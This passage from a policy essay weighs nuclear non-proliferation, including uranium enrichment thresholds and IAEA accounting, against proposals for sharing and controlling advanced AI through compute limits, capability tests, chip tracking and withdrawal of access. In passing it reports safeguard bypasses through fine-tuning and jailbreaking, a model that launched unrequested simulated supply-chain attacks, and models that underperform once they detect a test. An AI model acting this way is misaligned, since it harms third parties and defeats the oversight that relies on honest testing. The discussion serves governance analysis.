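Sharing can also spread danger when everyone keeps to the terms, which is why the fourth premise is separate. Indian and Pakistani scientists who trained in the United States took their knowledge home legally. Building a country's own AI expertise, one of the benefits O'Keefe lists, could have the same effect. Taken literally, the premise is almost certainly too strong, because most useful help adds some capability. The argument needs only a weaker version, that the limits reduce the danger more than the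 sharing increases it. Whether they do depends on what recipients would have done without the offer, which is also the hardest thing to establish about Atoms for Peace.

The last premise applies to the leader as well as the recipients. O'Keefe worries that governments will favour their own companies, and Emery-Xu and colleagues worry that great powers will overlook violations by friends. The leader could also withdraw access for unrelated reasons, such as to win a trade dispute. A recipient that fears this will try to build its own AI or find a second supplier, which will weaken the leader's ability to enforce the terms by threatening a cutoff. O'Keefe suggests procedures to restrain the more powerful members when they coordinate export controls. Recipients would need similar protection against arbitrary cutoffs, but the United States and its allies would then have to accept limits on their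 own strongest means of enforcement.

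## Whether AI has an equivalent of weapons-grade material

To share the safe uses of AI and withhold the dangerous ones, a supplier has to be able to tell them apart. Nuclear suppliers could sell fuel that runs a power station but cannot explode, and refuse to sell uranium that can. Even so, a country can do most of the work of making bomb material before its uranium is able to explode. Critics of the nuclear analogy often object that AI has no such distinction between safe and dangerous material, but they assume the nuclear distinction was clearer than it was.

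### How the work of enrichment adds up

The IAEA's main threshold is 20% uranium-235, which separates low-enriched from highly enriched uranium. Enriching uranium from 20% to the roughly 90% used in a bomb takes much less effort than reaching 20% from the 3 to 5% used in power stations, even though the gap in percentages is much larger.

Engineers measure this effort in separative work units (SWU), which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes as the amount of effort required to reach a given level of enrichment. A plant takes in uranium, called the feed, and splits it into a product with more uranium-235 and a leftover, called the tails, with less. The calculation uses a function of the uranium-235 fraction *x*:

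*V*(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln(*x* / (1 − *x*))

This is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture becomes purer in either one. The work is the total value of what comes out minus the value of what went in. For masses *P* of product, *T* of tails and *F* of feed, with uranium-235 fractions *p*, *t* and *f*, that gives

*W* = *P* × *V*(*p*) + *T* × *V*(*t*) − *F* × *V*(*f*)

The plant only sorts atoms, so each kilogram of product requires (*p* − *t*)/(*f* − *t*) kilograms of feed. SciPython's *Uranium enrichment and the separative work unit (SWU)* (2020) provides code for the whole calculation.

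The physicist John Holdren's *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* assumes that the feed is natural uranium at 0.7% and that the plant leaves 0.3% in the tails. Under these assumptions, making one kilogram of 90% uranium takes 224 kilograms of natural uranium and about 195 SWU. If the plant first enriches to 20%, it needs 4.55 kilograms at 38.7 SWU per kilogram, or 176 SWU in total. Turning that into one kilogram at 90% takes only another 18.5 SWU, so the plant has done just over 90% of the work by the time it reaches 20%.

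| Uranium-235 content | Typical use | Amount needed for 1 kg at 90% | Share of the work already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | Natural uranium | 224 kg | None |
| 5% | Power stations | 19 kg | 71% |
| 20% | Research reactors | 4.6 kg | 91% |
| 60% | Iran's most enriched stock in 2025 | 1.5 kg | 98% |
| 90% | Bombs | 1 kg | All |

The result hardly depends on how much uranium-235 is assumed to remain in the tails. Plants usually leave between 0.2 and 0.4%, and across that range the share of the work completed by the time uranium reaches 20% enrichment stays between about 90 and 91%. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also puts this share at about 90%.

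The early stages of enrichment take the most work because that is when most of the uranium-238 comes out. A thousand atoms of natural uranium include about seven of uranium-235. If a plant loses none of those seven, it has to remove 860 atoms of uranium-238 to reach 5%, another 105 to reach 20%, and only 27 more to reach 90%.

Before the American strikes of June 2025, Iran had 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, according to a leaked IAEA report that Holdren cites. He estimates that Iran had used about 55,000 separative work units (SWU) to produce this stock, and that enriching it to 93% would take about 1,500 more. Iran's centrifuges could do at least 60,000 SWU a year, so in theory this last step would have taken about nine days. Holdren adds that 60% uranium can already be used in a bomb, though a heavier or weaker one.

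### How 20% became the line

The 20% line goes back to Atoms for Peace, as Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) recount in *Science*. In 1954, when the United States was preparing to export research reactors, its Los Alamos laboratory studied which grades of uranium would work in a weapon. The Atomic Energy Commission concluded that uranium enriched to less than 10% was unusable in any quantity, while uranium enriched to between 10 and 20% was usable if a country had enough of it. It still allowed exports of uranium enriched up to 20%, provided the quantities were too small for a weapon, partly because reactors that ran on less enriched fuel cost more. Later American rules on protecting nuclear material dropped the quantity condition and treated all uranium below 20% as unusable in weapons.

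The missing condition matters again because designers of many new reactors want hundreds or thousands of kilograms of fuel enriched to just under 20%. Kemp and colleagues argue that a single reactor might hold enough for a bomb, and they would limit most fuel to 10–12%. The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body, objected in an open letter. Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, reply that such a bomb would be extremely difficult to build and that, as far as they know, no weapons laboratory has tested one. A lower limit would also rule out some reactor designs or push them towards plutonium, which can itself be used in bombs.

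Cosgrove and Read think governments should set the limit by weighing risks against benefits. In January 2025 the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons, announced plans to study the risks. *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2025) reports that she listed the type of reactor and the quantity and form of the fuel as important factors, alongside enrichment. Seventy years after the Los Alamos study, specialists still disagree about the enrichment level at which uranium becomes dangerous, and part of their disagreement is about cost rather than physics. Enrichment also doesn't measure the risk from plutonium, which India obtained from a reactor that ran on natural uranium.

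Roehrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, rejects the idea that nuclear technology has hard lines and AI does not. She writes that most proliferation crises "centered around opposing views of where the line is", and that governments adopted the controls they could agree on rather than the most reliable ones. India and Iran fit her account, since India called its nuclear explosion peaceful and Iran said its uranium enriched to 20% was reactor fuel. But "most" may be too strong. Israel hid its plutonium plant and Taiwan resumed its nuclear work in secret, which suggests that both knew they had crossed the line.

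A line based on uranium enrichment still has two advantages that a negotiated line for AI might lack. Uranium enriched to less than about 6% cannot sustain the fast chain reaction that a bomb needs, so everyone can accept it as safe unless it is enriched further. Any competent laboratory can also measure a sample's enrichment and get the same answer, and governments accepted that scale even when they disagreed about where on it to draw the line.

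### The case that AI cannot have such a line

In an AI Frontiers essay, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn call nuclear non-proliferation the wrong framework for AI. They argue that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, that suppliers can't reliably withhold any of its inputs, and that its strategic value rises gradually. Each of these differences would make it harder to separate safe AI from dangerous AI, but none quite shows that it is impossible.

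Nuclear power provides less than a tenth of the world's energy, and debates about it are closely tied to weapons. Most uses of AI are likely to be commercial, and many military ones involve tasks such as decision support. Horowitz and Kahn accept that AI might help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, but they treat it as one factor among several, like having more physics PhDs, and point out that governments do not regulate degrees like weapons. That comparison is not entirely reassuring, because Fuhrmann found that training foreign scientists was one of the kinds of civilian nuclear aid that raised the risk of weapons programmes.

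A technology with thousands of harmless uses can also have a few dangerous ones that a supplier could refuse to support. Chemistry is at least as general as AI, yet the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts particular chemicals. So the generality of AI is a good argument against restricting the whole technology, but a weaker one against restricting particular abilities. Hatz finds that proposals for arms control in military AI often take this narrower approach, because broad bans would be very hard to verify.

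Horowitz and Kahn compare the nuclear system to an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody can get elsewhere. They think advanced chips don't meet this condition because smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of them to China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms can do more with fewer chips. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, argues instead that countries can regulate AI "from the ground up" by controlling access to these chips.

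Horowitz and Kahn make nuclear material sound more naturally scarce than it was. Groves failed to monopolise uranium ore, and suppliers later controlled mostly the industrial capacity to enrich it, which is more like a chip factory than a mineral deposit. But controlling chips limits who can build advanced AI of any kind. Even if only one country could make them, this would not separate safe uses from dangerous ones, because the same chips can train a model to design medicines or to attack computer networks.

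Horowitz and Kahn argue that even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's strategic position, while AI becomes more useful by degrees, though they allow that superintelligence might change this. But enrichment is also a matter of degree, and governments still drew a line at 20%. Horowitz and Kahn's stronger point is that freely available models may follow the best ones closely enough for most military and criminal purposes, in which case restricting the best ones achieves little. Producing a kilogram of 90% enriched uranium takes as much separative work as it did in 1945, but an ability that only one AI company has this year may soon be free to download.

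One proposal would build on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration instead of a nuclear-style system. Such bodies would still have to set thresholds, since a drug regulator decides whether each product is safe enough to sell.

### Drawing the line by training compute

The amount of compute used in training is the easiest candidate to measure. A developer can estimate it before training starts. Belfield proposes that governments supervise anyone who uses more than about 10²⁶ calculations. The nuclear counterpart is the IAEA's "significant quantity", which is eight kilograms for plutonium. In a 2024 policy brief, the Peace Research Center Prague warned that a significant quantity of compute would keep changing because algorithms keep improving.

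Suppose, for illustration, that better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. A model that takes 10²⁶ calculations today would take about 1.3 × 10²⁵ in three years, so a threshold fixed at 10²⁶ would miss it. The threshold would have to fall to keep covering the same danger. Belfield wants his threshold to rise so that it continues to cover only the most advanced models. Each choice makes sense for its purpose, but a single threshold cannot serve both.

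Compute is also a poor guide to what a model can do. A small model trained on biological data might be more dangerous in that field than a much larger general one, and users can often get better results from a finished model by letting it work for longer. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) proposes combining compute thresholds with limits on which queries people can run and at what scale, and checks on who uses frontier models through the cloud. An adversary would find it much harder to evade all of these than one or two. Compute thresholds are probably most useful for deciding which models to test. O'Keefe's Chips for Peace relies on control of chips, but it would leave models without dangerous capabilities to national law, so it needs those tests too.

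### Drawing the line by measured capability

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer must restrict a model or protect it better. To see whether a model has reached one, testers might have it try to break into simulated computer networks, or compare how well people do a laboratory task with and without its help. A supplier can learn more about the danger from these results than from the number of calculations used to train the model, but the results are harder to interpret.

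OpenAI's framework for dangerous capabilities includes the levels High and Critical. According to the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks, the company treated the model as High for cyber ability in February 2026 as a precaution. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) covers its next such decision, on GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August the company announced that it "cannot rule out" the unreleased model being at the Critical level, and on 1 September it named Astra its first Critical model. By contrast, a laboratory testing uranium can usually determine whether it has reached 20% enrichment.

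A model can also be dangerous below a given threshold. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) warns that Mythos without model safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but Anthropic judged that Mythos had not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

OpenAI and Anthropic each chose their own levels and decided whether their models had reached them. The US government has begun making its own assessments. Executive Order 14409 provides for a classified assessment of models' cyber capabilities and for early access by "trusted partners", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. Keeping the tests secret makes it harder for developers to train models to pass them, but a foreign government that agreed to limits based on those tests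 could not check the results.

### Whether model safeguards work like low enrichment

Developers can also offer the same model with different levels of protection. Anthropic released one model both as Fable, with stronger safeguards, and as Mythos, with fewer. According to OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026), the public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI plans to widen access and loosen these restrictions through its Daybreak programme. Axios, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026), reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities.

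Reactor fuel cannot explode because it contains too little uranium-235, and its owner would need an enrichment plant to make it weapons-grade. Fable does not differ from Mythos in this way, because they are the same model and the dangerous abilities are present in both. Safeguards only make those abilities harder to use. Developers usually train the model to refuse certain requests and add classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers.

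The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra in a simulation with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software or services they rely on, in 29.2% of runs. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the task. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs. These figures measure how often the models attacked without instructions, not how much either would help a human attacker, but they do show that Astra could carry out such an attack with the classifiers off.

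Someone with uranium enriched to 5% still has to do 29% of the separative work needed to reach 90%, and needs an enrichment plant to do it. But a person who obtains a model's weights only has to remove the safeguards, which takes far less compute than training the model did. Safeguards are therefore more like the electronic lock on a warhead than like low enrichment. The lock leaves the bomb just as powerful, and a thief with enough time might defeat it.

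Most users of Fable or Astra never have the weights, because they send their requests to someone else's servers. This is a little like buying electricity from a reactor in another country without handling the fuel. The comparison understates the risk from AI, since nobody can turn electricity into a bomb, while a user who tricks a model into answering a dangerous request gets the help at once. This safeguard also lasts only as long as the supplier prevents the weights from being copied.

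Developers might be able to make a model closer to low-enriched fuel, for example by leaving texts about dangerous biology out of the training data so that it never learns the material. Hatz describes a related idea from Hickey (2024), who studied the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union banned a class of missiles. Hickey argues for making permitted AI systems technically easier to distinguish from restricted ones, so that inspectors can check them later.

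This would be difficult for cyber abilities, because finding a flaw in software takes the same skill whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it. A model without that skill would be of little use to defenders. This is a good reason to distinguish between users as well as between uses, as OpenAI does when it reserves Astra's full cyber abilities for selected testers. A supplier that did the same in a bargain between countries would have to decide which governments to trust.

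### Commitments triggered by tests

In the blog series *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*, Prasad and Hatz argue that it is hard to trade access for restraint because AI "lacks an obvious 'weapons-grade' equivalent" and it is so difficult to verify that an advanced model is safe. They would move beyond hardware restrictions and focus on preventing dangerous capabilities. If-then commitments, the subject of the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), are one way to do this. They require certain protections if a model has a certain capability. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, its developer might have to secure the weights and block such requests before releasing it.

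Under the resulting bargain, as Prasad and Hatz describe it, development continues unless tests set off an agreed trigger. This could appeal to people who disagree about the danger, since those who doubt that a capability will ever appear lose little by promising to act if it does. The Carnegie Endowment wrote in 2024 that even the most powerful models could not yet pose the catastrophic risks it had in mind, including much stronger cyberattacks. OpenAI's decision on Astra suggests that tests would already have set off some triggers.

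An if-then commitment could apply the same trigger to a leading American company and to a laboratory in a country that receives American help, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty made an exception for the five states that already had bombs. But an if-then commitment only sets limits, so suppliers would have to add an offer to make it a version of Atoms for Peace, such as free use of models below the trigger and supervised access to models above it.

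The commitment depends on tests that can find a model's dangerous abilities, and a few failed attempts are weak evidence that a model lacks one. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 1% of independent attempts. Testers who try 100 times have a 37% chance of never seeing it succeed (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), while an attacker who tries 1,000 times is almost certain to succeed at least once. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, testers need about 300 attempts with no successes. Even then, the result applies only to the instructions and tools they used, and a more skilful attacker might do better.

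The capability level that triggers protections has to be somewhat below the dangerous level, because models may improve between tests and protections take time to build. A trigger level that is too low will restrict useful models for little gain, which is also the objection to a 10% limit on reactor fuel. Test scores may be too high if the training data included the test questions, or too low if the model detects the test and performs below its ability. Once a model reaches the trigger level, someone must also test whether the required protections work.

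Rivals making an agreement would have to accept the same tests and trust whoever ran them. Publishing the tests would let everyone check the results, but it would also help developers train their models to pass, and some tests might reveal information useful to attackers. The IAEA never had to negotiate how to measure uranium enrichment, although it spent years negotiating what its inspectors could see.

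## Whether shared AI can be counted, inspected and taken back

A supplier that shares AI has to find out what recipients do with it and be able to stop them if they break the terms. Nuclear inspectors have an easier job because they keep accounts of a material they can weigh, though even they have sometimes lost track of it.

### How inspectors keep count of nuclear material

Nuclear safeguards work much like bookkeeping. The operator of a plant records how much fissile material it has at the start of a period, adds what arrives, subtracts what leaves, and measures what remains at the end. If *S* is the starting stock, *R* the receipts, *D* the deliveries and *E* the stock at the end, the amount unaccounted for is

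*M* = *S* + *R* − *D* − *E*

Suppose a plant starts a month with 300 kilograms of plutonium, receives 600 and ships 580. It should have 320 left. If inspectors find only 310, ten kilograms are missing.

Inspectors can't assume that missing plutonium was stolen, because every measurement has an error and some plutonium sticks to pipes and tanks. A large separation plant may handle 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, so a 1% error is 80 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs. Inspectors therefore take stock more often at such plants and rely on cameras, seals and automatic monitors. Power stations are much easier to inspect, because their fuel comes in numbered assemblies that inspectors can count. A spent assembly from a large reactor typically contains four or five kilograms of plutonium.

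The IAEA's "significant quantity" is eight kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Both figures are conventions that allow for waste in manufacture, and the US government has said that four kilograms of plutonium can be enough for a bomb.

Inspectors also have to notice a loss before someone can turn the material into a weapon. The IAEA has traditionally aimed to detect the loss of a significant quantity within about a month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and a year for natural or low-enriched uranium.

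A supplier can also ask for its fuel back. The spent fuel from a reactor that generates 1,000 megawatts of electricity contains about 250 kilograms of plutonium for each year of operation, or some thirty significant quantities. When Russia agreed in 2005 to supply fuel for Iran's Bushehr power station, it required Iran to return the fuel after use. Spent fuel has to cool for years before anyone can ship it, but it can't be copied, so a recipient that returns it no longer has the plutonium.

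Inspectors may find a violation and still be unable to stop it. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a study of five international security agreements for lessons about AI, lists inspecting facilities among the IAEA's core powers. The agency can report a violation to the UN Security Council but cannot punish anyone. In 1992 its samples from North Korea indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. North Korea refused to let inspectors into two suspect sites, and it tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

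Iran suspended cooperation with the agency after the strikes of June 2025. Inspectors could then no longer confirm the location of its 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which contain about ten significant quantities. Brundage concludes in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that a similar agency for AI may be necessary for some purposes but would not settle the geopolitical disputes.

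### Counting chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry and colleagues, argues that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms because governments can detect large concentrations of it, measure it and deny people access to it, and because only a few companies make the chips. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) concludes that, with enough preparation, checking AI development that relies on thousands of specialised chips would be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already managed. But governments would first need affordable ways to inspect hardware without exposing secrets, and at least a partial inspection system they could expand quickly.

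In some ways chips are easier to keep track of than plutonium. They are separate objects with serial numbers, so counting them involves no measurement error. Large groups are also hard to hide, because 100,000 recent AI chips use roughly 150 megawatts with cooling, and satellites can see the buildings and power lines. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global chip registry, a documented chain of custody from factory to data centre, and checks on buyers and on where the chips are after the sale.

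A border detector may find plutonium in a lorry by its radiation, but AI chips give off none, and a crate of them looks like any other crate of electronics. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The smugglers had falsified shipping papers to hide where the chips were going. Gomes also quotes a warning from Sastry and colleagues that people who lose access will rent cloud computing or use larger numbers of weaker chips.

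Chips also lose their value much faster than nuclear material. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so material stolen in 1960 would still work in a bomb. A five-year-old AI chip is slow and expensive to run compared with a new one. This helps the supplier, because recipients have to keep coming back for new chips and smuggled ones matter less each year. But the turnover makes chips harder to account for. If 5% of 100,000 chips fail every year, inspectors have to check that 5,000 chips went to scrap.

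### What a tenth of the chips could do

Suppose a country receives 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of an H100. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40% of that speed. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, and in that time they would perform

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

If the government secretly diverted a tenth of the chips to its own project, the project would get about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. OpenAI has not published how many operations it used to train GPT-4, released in March 2023, but outside estimates are around 2 × 10²⁵. The project's total would also exceed the 10²⁵ operations at which, as Gomes explains, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

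Inspectors would not detect the diversion by counting the chips. All 100,000 would still be in place, because a diverted chip can stay in its rack and run a different program. By contrast, somebody who wants to turn reactor fuel into a bomb has to remove it and process it.

No fixed number of chips corresponds to eight kilograms of plutonium, because fewer chips can do the same work by running longer. At the speed assumed here, about 6,400 chips could match the estimated computation used to train GPT-4 in 90 days, and about 1,600 could do it in a year. A country with half the plutonium needed for a bomb can't make up the shortfall by waiting. Inspectors would therefore have to track how long the chips ran and what they ran.

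At $25,000 per chip, the $160 million in the smuggling case would have bought 6,400 chips. That is enough for a training run the size of GPT-4's, but only if one buyer received them all and could connect them with fast networking.

It is hard to tell from these figures how dangerous the resulting model would be. People have used GPT-4 since 2023 without causing a catastrophe, and better models are now free to download. But training methods have improved, so the same amount of compute now produces a more capable model. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 2026 achieve as much as 5 × 10²⁶ would have in 2022, when OpenAI trained GPT-4. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore propose that a panel of experts regularly revise any compute limit.

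The government might also use the diverted chips to run a model instead of training one, which a limit on training compute would not cover. If it had stolen the weights of a frontier model that needs 10¹² operations to produce each fragment of text, the 10,000 chips, running at 10% of their full speed, would produce a million fragments a second. That is enough for 20,000 AI agents that each write 50 fragments a second.

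### Checking where chips are and what they run

Locating a chip looks like the easier task. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key built into it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but cannot speed it up. The method fails if somebody extracts the key or unplugs the chip, though a supplier would notice that an unplugged chip had stopped replying.

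The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, proposed requiring a way to verify the location of exported AI chips. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, a podcast episode published after the 2026 elections, Wiblin thinks both parties would probably support stronger enforcement against chip smuggling. Even perfect location checks would miss the 10,000 diverted chips in the example, because those chips never moved.

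To find those, inspectors would need to know what the chips were running. A chip could produce a signed record of its software, which engineers call attestation. Other designs would limit what a chip can do. It might stop after a set number of operations until the supplier issued a new licence, or work only in a fixed group too small for a large training run. Al Ramiah and colleagues include several such designs in their plan but acknowledge that some, especially those requiring new hardware, are not ready for use.

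In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a chip that would run existing models efficiently but be impractical for training new ones. Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explained the idea in an interview with the science magazine Nautilus (*There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*). They want these "inference-only" chips to replace ordinary AI chips during a roughly ten-year pause in training. For a supplier that wants to share AI, such a chip would be the closest equivalent to low-enriched fuel, since the recipient could use it every day but could not easily build a frontier model with it. The chips could still run stolen weights unless, as Holliday suggests, they accepted only approved models. Ordinary chips that countries already have would also remain a problem.

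Inspectors also have difficulty determining what a model will do. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) compares this with telling apart two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25. They had the same first stage, but the 1987 missile treaty banned only the SS-20, so inspectors distinguished them by the neutrons they gave off. A model's weights give no comparable outward sign of its behavior, and researchers still can't reliably predict that behavior by examining the model's internals.

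Martin and Kelly (2026) are more hopeful in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published in Just Security. They argue that governments can constrain how companies develop and release frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Inspection would then be more like supervising a power station's safety procedures than weighing plutonium. Auditors could check that a developer ran the required tests and kept its logs. But they would see only the projects the developer showed them, so they would still need to count chips to look for secret projects.

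*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) begins its warnings from arms control with a dispute in early 1963 over a ban on all nuclear tests. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, while the Soviet Union offered no more than three. That summer they agreed to ban tests everywhere except underground, where a small explosion is hardest to tell from an earthquake. An AI agreement could similarly start with the largest data centres, which are visible from outside, and leave small projects for later, but those projects would then be the obvious way to cheat.

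Nobody has built a verification system that a rival would trust. The dialogue the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 has no verification mechanism, as War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out. Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the AI security firm Gladstone AI, said in an interview (Shapira, *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*) that the technology to confirm that China had halted AI development does not exist. Baker's more optimistic conclusion depended on preparations that governments have mostly not made. A friendly recipient would be easier to check than China, because it could let the supplier's engineers install monitoring equipment before the chips arrived.

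### What a supplier could take back

The main forms of sharing differ in what the supplier can see and what it can withdraw. From the easiest to withdraw to the hardest, they are:

| | What the supplier can see | How it can stop the sharing | What the recipient keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access to a model | Requests and answers | Close accounts within hours | Answers, code and skills |
| Chips in the supplier's data centre | Who uses them and how much | Close accounts within hours | Weights of any model it trained and copied |
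| Exported chips | Where it sent them, and perhaps where they are now | Refuse replacements, repairs and software updates | The chips, until they break or fall behind |
| Weights | Nothing after the transfer | It cannot | The model, and every copy of it |

Remote access ranks highest, but a supplier cannot take back what a customer has already learned through it. If a model finds a flaw in another country's power grid, the customer still knows about the flaw after the account is closed. Many suppliers also let customers retrain a hosted model, which can weaken its safeguards. Gomes describes an experiment in which Qi and colleagues did this to GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's retraining service, with ten examples and for less than 20 cents. A careful supplier would therefore restrict retraining for some countries.

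Rented chips rank high only while the supplier controls the building. A government can seize a data centre on its own territory, a danger the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants considered for nuclear plants. Exported chips would rank higher if they needed a regularly renewed licence to run, because the supplier could stop them by refusing to renew it.

No one can recall model weights once they leave the provider's control, as Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* notes. According to Gomes, the UK's AI Security Institute found that a few dozen training examples can remove an open-weight model's safeguards within minutes. Stolen weights can't be recalled either. Wiblin thinks it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is stealing weights from American companies, and if it is, cutting off remote access to those models would achieve little.

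### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

The US government tested withdrawal in June 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners on 9 June, and on 12 June the government ordered it, under export control law, to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered its own foreign employees and did not give details of the security concern. American export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export.

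Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, Americans included, although the order did not require a general shutdown. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The government let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable returned on 1 July.

A supplier can therefore withdraw a hosted model from the whole world almost at once, which nobody could do with reactors or chips. Anthropic could not withdraw its models selectively, but enforcing a bargain between countries would not always require sorting users by nationality. A supplier could close a government's accounts and block the companies it had licensed in that country, though people there might still get access through foreign resellers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advises companies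 to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality (Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). Better controls would make a future cutoff easier to target and probably more tempting to order.

The shutdown is much weaker evidence about whether withdrawal reduces danger. The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic said its tests showed that several less capable models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if the result was right, anyone who wanted this ability could switch to another model.

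The episode also doesn't show how much leverage a supplier has over a country. Customers had used Fable for only three days, and Anthropic's other models stayed online, so few people could have come to depend on it. A cutoff would do far more harm after several years, once hospitals and ministries had built their work around a model.

The restrictions produced safety commitments from Anthropic, an American company under American law, but none from a foreign government. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the company agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but stops more harmless requests.

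### What recipients would have to accept

Foreign customers lost access to Fable although nobody had accused them of breaking any terms, and they had no part in the talks that restored it. A government that relies on an American model has to consider that this could happen again for reasons unrelated to its own conduct. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) notes that the US government lifted the restrictions through informal negotiations, and cites two legal scholars who consider this kind of presidential regulation less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary law.

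The model may also come back changed. Bove (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. He may have meant only that the model was secure. But a foreign ministry that uses Fable to prepare for trade talks with Washington would want to know what had changed.

Nuclear customers had the same worry, and Britain had learned in 1946 that Washington could cut off even a wartime partner. In 1963 the United States agreed to fuel India's Tarapur power station for thirty years. In 1978 Congress passed an export law requiring customers to accept inspections at all their nuclear sites. India refused, and after American deliveries stopped, France took over the supply and the station kept running.

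Unreliable supply can turn a bargain into a loss for the country that accepts it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country gains 10 a year from access to AI and loses 8 from the limits it accepts in return, for a net gain of 2. If a sudden cutoff would set it back 30, and it expects one unrelated to its conduct every ten years, its expected loss from cutoffs is 3 a year, so taking part leaves it 1 a year worse off. The supplier has to make unjustified cutoffs less likely, not simply make cutoffs less painful, because the same loss of 30 discourages the country from cheating.

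Without such assurances, many governments will want weights they can keep. Gomes, who advises a regional government in Brazil, cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing power and China about 15%. Most countries cannot train a frontier model, so downloading one may be their best protection against a cutoff. Gomes argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative pushes people towards smuggled chips, foreign providers and models that nobody monitors. The smuggling case shows that some of this happens, but not how much of it a supervised offer would prevent. Even with such an offer, some of the buyers might have wanted chips that nobody could monitor.

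In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) wants the US government to have intermediate options, such as blocking one dangerous function and leaving the rest of the model running. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases but wants a transparent process, set out in law and based on technical facts. An international bargain could go further and require notice, published reasons and a hearing before a neutral panel.

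Each of these protections would also help a country that was cheating. With remote access, the supplier could limit the harm by blocking dangerous requests while the panel deliberated. Limiting the harm would be harder with chips. If the supplier had to give 30 days' notice before acting, the 10,000 diverted chips in the earlier example could perform another 10²⁵ operations in that time.

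## Whether the political conditions of the nuclear bargain exist for AI

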